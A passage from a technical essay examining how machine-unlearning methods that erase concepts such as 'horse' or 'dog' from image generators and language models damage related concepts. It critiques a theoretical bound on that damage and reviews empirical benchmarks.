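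1. Choose a layer and a step, and average the layer's activations over the whole picture, so that each prompt gives one vector. The activation region of "horse" is the set of vectors from all prompts that produce a picture of a horse.
2. Thicken each region by adding every point within a distance $\rho$ of it. The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the fraction of the thickened horse region that the thickened regions of other concepts also cover.
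3. Assume that generation is smooth. If two vectors are a distance $d$ apart, the probability that the picture contains a horse differs by at most $Ld$, whether the vectors come from two prompts or from the original and edited models.
4. Assume that erasing horses moves every vector in the horse region by at least some distance $\Delta$. If the edited model draws a horse with probability at most $\varepsilon$, smoothness implies that $\Delta$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
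5. Assume that prompts for other concepts land in the overlap at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the time. (This assumption appears only in the full proof.)
6. The vectors for those prompts must then move by at least $\Delta$ too. If $\gamma$ is the average movement for other concepts,

$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

For example, Wang and colleagues estimate that $L$ is about 0.174 at one layer. For the edited model to draw a horse at most 5% of the time, each horse vector has to move by at least 5.5. Other concepts then have to move by an average of at least 4.4 if the overlap is 0.81, and at least 1.5 if it is 0.27.

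To estimate the overlap, they ran 50 prompts for each concept and counted how many of the target's vectors were close to a vector from some neighbouring concept. "Close" meant no farther apart than the median distance between two of the target's own vectors. The estimate was 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

They then erased each of these targets with thirteen methods. An image classifier checked whether the edited model still drew the target when a prompt named it or gave only its typical surroundings (such as a racetrack for a jockey), and whether the model could still draw the neighbours. No method averaged over 90% erasure while keeping over 80% of the neighbours. STEREO, which trains the model to resist attempts to bring the target back, erased 99.8% but kept only 18% of the neighbours. SEOT, which adjusts the numerical encoding of the prompt,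 kept 85% of the neighbours but erased only 83%, and the target still appeared for about a quarter of the indirect prompts. TRUST, which changes only neurons associated with the target, came closest to doing both, erasing 94% and keeping 76% of the neighbours.

The table compares the targets with the lowest and highest overlap.

| Method | Castle erased | Castle's neighbours kept | Dog erased | Dog's neighbours kept |
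|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 88% | 83% | 75% | 94% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 83% | 96% | 63% |
| SEOT | 98% | 98% | 68% | 84% |
| STEREO | 100% | 32% | 100% | 2% |

Two methods erased "castle" thoroughly with little damage, but no method did so for "dog". ESD preserved more of the neighbours of "dog" than of "castle", but it also erased "dog" less thoroughly.

### Whether the damage is unavoidable

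Suppose a developer leaves the image generator unchanged but adds a filter that replaces every finished picture of a horse with a blank one. The system never shows a horse, but the vectors at the measured layer don't change. The probability of a horse falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of zero, so no value of $L$ satisfies the smoothness assumption, and the theorem doesn't apply. Changing only weights after the measured layer could have a similar effect, although the output of each step feeds into the next, so the layer's activations might eventually change too.

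SEOT, one of the thirteen methods, comes close to being an exception. Wang and colleagues report that it suppressed most direct requests but had no measurable effect on the activations at a late layer where they compared methods. They tested smoothness by varying the prompts given to the unedited model, but the proof requires smoothness between the original model and the edited one.

The last step of the proof has a more serious problem. Suppose each vector has just two coordinates. One runs from 0 to 10 and describes the scene, and the other is 0 for horses and 1 for donkeys. Two horses in randomly chosen scenes are typically about 2.9 apart, while a horse and a donkey in the same scene are only 1 apart. Every horse therefore counts as close to a donkey, and the estimated overlap is 1. (Calculated from the thickened regions, it is about 0.8.)

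Suppose an edit changes the second coordinate of every horse from 0 to 1, so that the model draws a donkey whenever someone asks for a horse. The stated assumptions hold with $L = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$. According to the theorem, the donkey vectors must move by at least 0.8 on average, but they haven't moved at all. The proof applies the horse region's minimum movement to everything within $\rho$ of it, on the grounds that movement varies continuously. But movement can vary continuously and still shrink from 1 to 0 between the horses and the donkeys. The theorem would also have to assume that an edit moves nearby concepts as much as the target, which is roughly its conclusion.

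The real estimates may have a similar weakness. The 50 prompts for each concept used the same templates with a different noun, so the overlap partly measures whether changing the animal moves the vector less than changing the scene does. The overlap can be high even if the model distinguishes horses from donkeys perfectly. Without the thickening, this couldn't happen, but the theorem would establish very little. By the smoothness assumption, two prompts with the same vector are equally likely to produce a horse, so any prompt in the overlap would also be a request for a picture containing a horse.

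TRUST moved the vectors for horses by 15.8 on average, those for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and those for castles and cars by 3.1. The other five methods Wang and colleagues measured this way also moved the vectors for related animals more than those for castles and cars. So current methods spread their effects to similar concepts, but the theorem doesn't show that a better method would have to.

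Wang and colleagues also offer a quantitative test. They assumed that STEREO moved the neighbours exactly as far as the bound requires and solved for $L$, which came out between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five targets. This can't show that the bound is correct, because any amount of movement would satisfy it for some $L$. The similar values show only that movement was roughly proportional to overlap. Even that depends on combining two layers, since they measured movement at a late layer and overlap at a middle one. The same calculation with their late-layer overlaps (0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat) gives an $L$ of about 0.0050 for castle and 0.0015 for cat.

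### Neighbours that belong to the target

A model that can still draw a labrador has not unlearned dogs. The method for finding neighbours selected concepts whose vectors were close to the target's, without checking whether they were kinds of the target. The table divides the full lists into concepts that are kinds of the target and concepts that are not.

| Target | Overlap | Kinds of the target | Other neighbours | Neighbours kept after STEREO |
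|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | None | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 32% |
| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten | Lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 28% |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, stallion, foal | Donkey, zebra, mule | 15% |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, cub | Koala | 14% |
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | None | 2% |

Some of these classifications are debatable, since a keep is part of a castle and some people would call a tiger a cat. But the five targets rank in the same order by overlap as by the proportion of their neighbours that are kinds of the target. STEREO's result for dog, which Wang and colleagues describe as the most severe trade-off in their evaluation, looks more like an almost perfect erasure of dogs. We can't tell from these five targets whether overlap causes damage or whether both are high when the neighbours are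 kinds of the target.

Wang and colleagues later added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car as targets. Nearly all the neighbours of these targets are kinds of the target, so that share varies much less, while the overlap ranges from 0.37 to 0.83. Across four methods, the average proportion of neighbours kept fell only from 65% for snake to 59% for car. So overlap makes a small difference when the share of neighbours that are kinds of the target is roughly constant.

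ESD's removal of "snake" mostly stopped the model from responding to that word. It was counted among the few clean removals because it erased 98% of snakes and kept 81% of the neighbouring concepts, but those neighbours were all kinds of snake: anacondas, boas, cobras, pythons, rattlesnakes, garter snakes and king snakes.

Some of the damage is real, though. Even if STEREO's removal of "cat" eliminated kittens completely, the model could have kept only about 35% of its ability to draw the four wild cats. After the removal of "castle", the model kept 32% of its ability to draw palaces, cathedrals and similar buildings, but 96% for unrelated things such as jellyfish.

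A model retrained without the target would show which losses unlearning should cause. Dolgova and Stich (2026) use this comparison for image classifiers in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. They count an unlearned model's error as collateral forgetting only if the retrained model would have got the same image right. After they removed the handwritten digit 9, the digits whose representations were most like those of 9 lost the most accuracy relative to the retrained model.

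They also derived the pattern for a simple linear model. A step of gradient ascent on a deleted example $x_f$ moves the parameters along $x_f$, so it changes the prediction for another example $x_q$ in proportion to $x_q \cdot x_f$. The extra squared error, compared with retraining, is then roughly proportional to

$$(x_q \cdot x_f)^2.$$

If all the vectors have length 1, an example with a dot product of 0.9 has nine times as much extra error as one with a dot product of 0.3. The retrained model doesn't have this error, so forgetting $x_f$ doesn't require it.

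Methods that give the forgotten examples random labels have a similar effect. In a simplified model, Dolgova and Stich prove that further training on all the retained examples can repair the predictions for those examples but not for new ones that resemble the forgotten ones. A model retrained without the forgotten examples wouldn't label them at random; a classifier that had never seen a 9 might usually label it a 4. Dolgova and Stich therefore trained a small network on the retained examples closest to the forget set and used its predictions in place of random labels. When they removed part of one class of object, this brought the unlearned model much closer to the retrained one, especially on pictures similar to the removed ones. Some of the damage to neighbours therefore comes from poorly chosen replacement labels.

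### Castle in two image generators

SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, has an overlap of 0.72 for castle, compared with 0.27 in the older model. The overlap for dog hardly changes, from 0.89 to 0.92, and the overlap for cat falls from 0.77 to 0.65. If capable models converge on the same concepts, we might expect castle to be about equally distinct in both.

However, the overlap in the older model also varies with the step and layer at which it is measured. For castle, it is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. At step 25, it ranges from 0 to 0.39 across six layers. The difference between the two generators is no larger than the difference between two steps in one of them, and nobody knows which layer and step of SDXL correspond to those chosen in the older model. In the text encoder of a third image generator, the same procedure gives an overlap of 0 for all five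 original targets.

So the overlap mostly describes how a network arranges its vectors at one point in its computation. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which variables different learners track, and two models could both track castles but place them at different distances from palaces. Comparing which concepts each model places closest together would be more relevant, because it doesn't depend on a threshold for "close". In both generators, horses, ponies and donkeys lie near one another and far from castles.

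### Well-connected facts

Entanglement within the target might also affect what survives. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, drew a graph of 1,296 characters, places and other entities from the Harry Potter books, linking those that appear together, and a similar graph for US senators. They scored each question by the entities it names:

$$\sum_n \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)},$$

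where $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the question names entity $n$ and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest central character or senator. A question that names Harry twice scores 2, and one that names only a character two links away from him scores about 0.72, provided no other central character is closer.

Before unlearning, four models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between score and accuracy of 0.39 to 0.51. Training the models to give generic answers weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly.

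If so, the same connections can protect a fact from one method and expose it to another. Researchers would then need to compare several methods before inferring the model's concepts from which facts survive.

However, the score describes the question rather than the fact. Shah and colleagues raised it by rewriting questions to name more entities, which increased the rate of correct answers after the generic-answer method from 11% to 69%. They take this as evidence that connectedness causes recall, but the extra names are also clues. Clues can't explain why the same kind of rewriting lowered the rate from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. But also after gradient ascent, all four models answered questions framed as requests from an authority correctly more often than the plain versions, for both subjects, even though the authority questions had the highest scores on average. The negative correlation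 may therefore depend on some feature of the wording other than connectedness.

### How damage falls with distance

In Li and colleagues' experiments, RMU damaged knowledge of computer security and introductory virology but left general biology and computer science mostly intact. An average over dozens of school subjects hides losses like these. When *RA$^2$* (2026) reduced the number of reference points that its method used to protect retained knowledge, accuracy on one test of knowledge near the forget set fell from 42% to 37%, while the general exam score hardly changed.

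In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of unlearning on topics ranging from the target to unrelated subjects. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write about 353,000 questions on them. They then tested Llama-3-8B after applying each of eight unlearning methods, including RMU. Accuracy fell most near the target with every method, and with nearly all of them it recovered as topics became more distant from the target.

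The shape of the curve differed between methods but hardly at all between models. Gandikota and colleagues' method produced nearly the same curve in four families of models, and RMU did so in two. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the pattern of damage is a property of the method. Wybitul and colleagues' results show that damage also depends on the model, since the same method did a quarter as much damage in a model that arranged its knowledge differently. Perhaps the four ordinary families gave similar curves because they arrange biology in similar ways. Convergence would predict this, although the models also have similar designs and learned from similar text.

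Unlearning can also damage knowledge of topics far from the forgotten one. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made 100 forget sets from ten groups of Wikipedia passages and used gradient ascent to unlearn each set. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on questions about the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on other passages in the same group, and 2.9 points on the other nine groups. As a fraction of the drop on the forgotten passages, the drop was about 0.39 within the same group (reach) and 0.31 in the other groups (spill), so most of the damage to other passages in the same group was not specific to that group.

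Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage from features such as how similar two sets of passages were in meaning, vocabulary and length. The best version of the predictor explained about 70% of the variation in how much damage spread from the forget set to a group of passages it had not seen. If text similarity alone predicts the damage this well, we learn less about the model by observing the damage.

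The choice of retained examples also affects how much neighbouring knowledge is damaged. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should LLMs Forget* that unlearning did more damage to retained examples that were closer to the forget set in the model's representations. When they trained on these examples more often, the score on neighbouring facts rose from 65 to 71 and the model still forgot the target almost as well, so those six points of damage were avoidable.

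### Whether damage near the target shows agreement

Suppose that removing "horse" damages a model's ability to draw donkeys. The damage crosses a boundary that people draw, since they know that a donkey isn't a horse. It may still follow human judgements of similarity, because people also think that donkeys are more like horses than castles are. If the damage is greatest for the things people find most similar to horses, then similarity in the model matches similarity as people judge it.

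Rinberg and colleagues have some direct evidence that the damage from unlearning follows an order of closeness that people mostly recognise. They used another neural network to measure how close articles were to a topic. They also showed people the topic with two related articles and asked which was closer. When one article was near the topic and the other distant by the network's measure, people chose the nearer one 85% to 97% of the time.

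So ordinary collateral damage is, if anything, weak evidence for shared concepts. Damage to things that people consider unrelated would be evidence of a mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones. When Rinberg and colleagues searched for articles related to Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, the results included blood oranges and the colour orange. If removing Agent Orange harmed a model's knowledge of blood oranges more than its knowledge of other herbicides, the model would be grouping Agent Orange by its name.

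Unlearning may also damage answers to questions that share the form of the forgotten ones. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier research in which questions with the same syntax were affected most. For example, forgetting when the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born could affect the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?" more than facts about other Italian historians. Peleg and colleagues tested questions of the same form about unrelated people, along with questions at several distances from the target, and found much more unwanted forgetting than an earlier benchmark had detected.

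Nobody would put Varchi and Trump in one category, so the syntax effect is a better candidate for a mismatch with human concepts than the damage to donkeys. But an unlearning method trained on questions may only learn to suppress answers to questions of that form. Researchers could check by unlearning the same facts from ordinary prose. If this no longer damaged answers about birthdays more than other answers, the syntax effect would have come from the question format of the forget set.

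Even if a model and people agree on which concepts are similar, they may not agree on where one concept ends and another begins. Damage that fades steadily from horses to donkeys to cows does not show a boundary between horses and donkeys. To look for one, researchers need cases where something outside a category looks more like its typical members than something inside it does. For example, they could make an image generator forget fish using only pictures of tuna and cod, with neither eels nor dolphins in the retain set. A dolphin looks more like a tuna than an eel does, but only the eel is a fish. The model would be following the human category if it lost eels and kept dolphins, and shape if it did the reverse.
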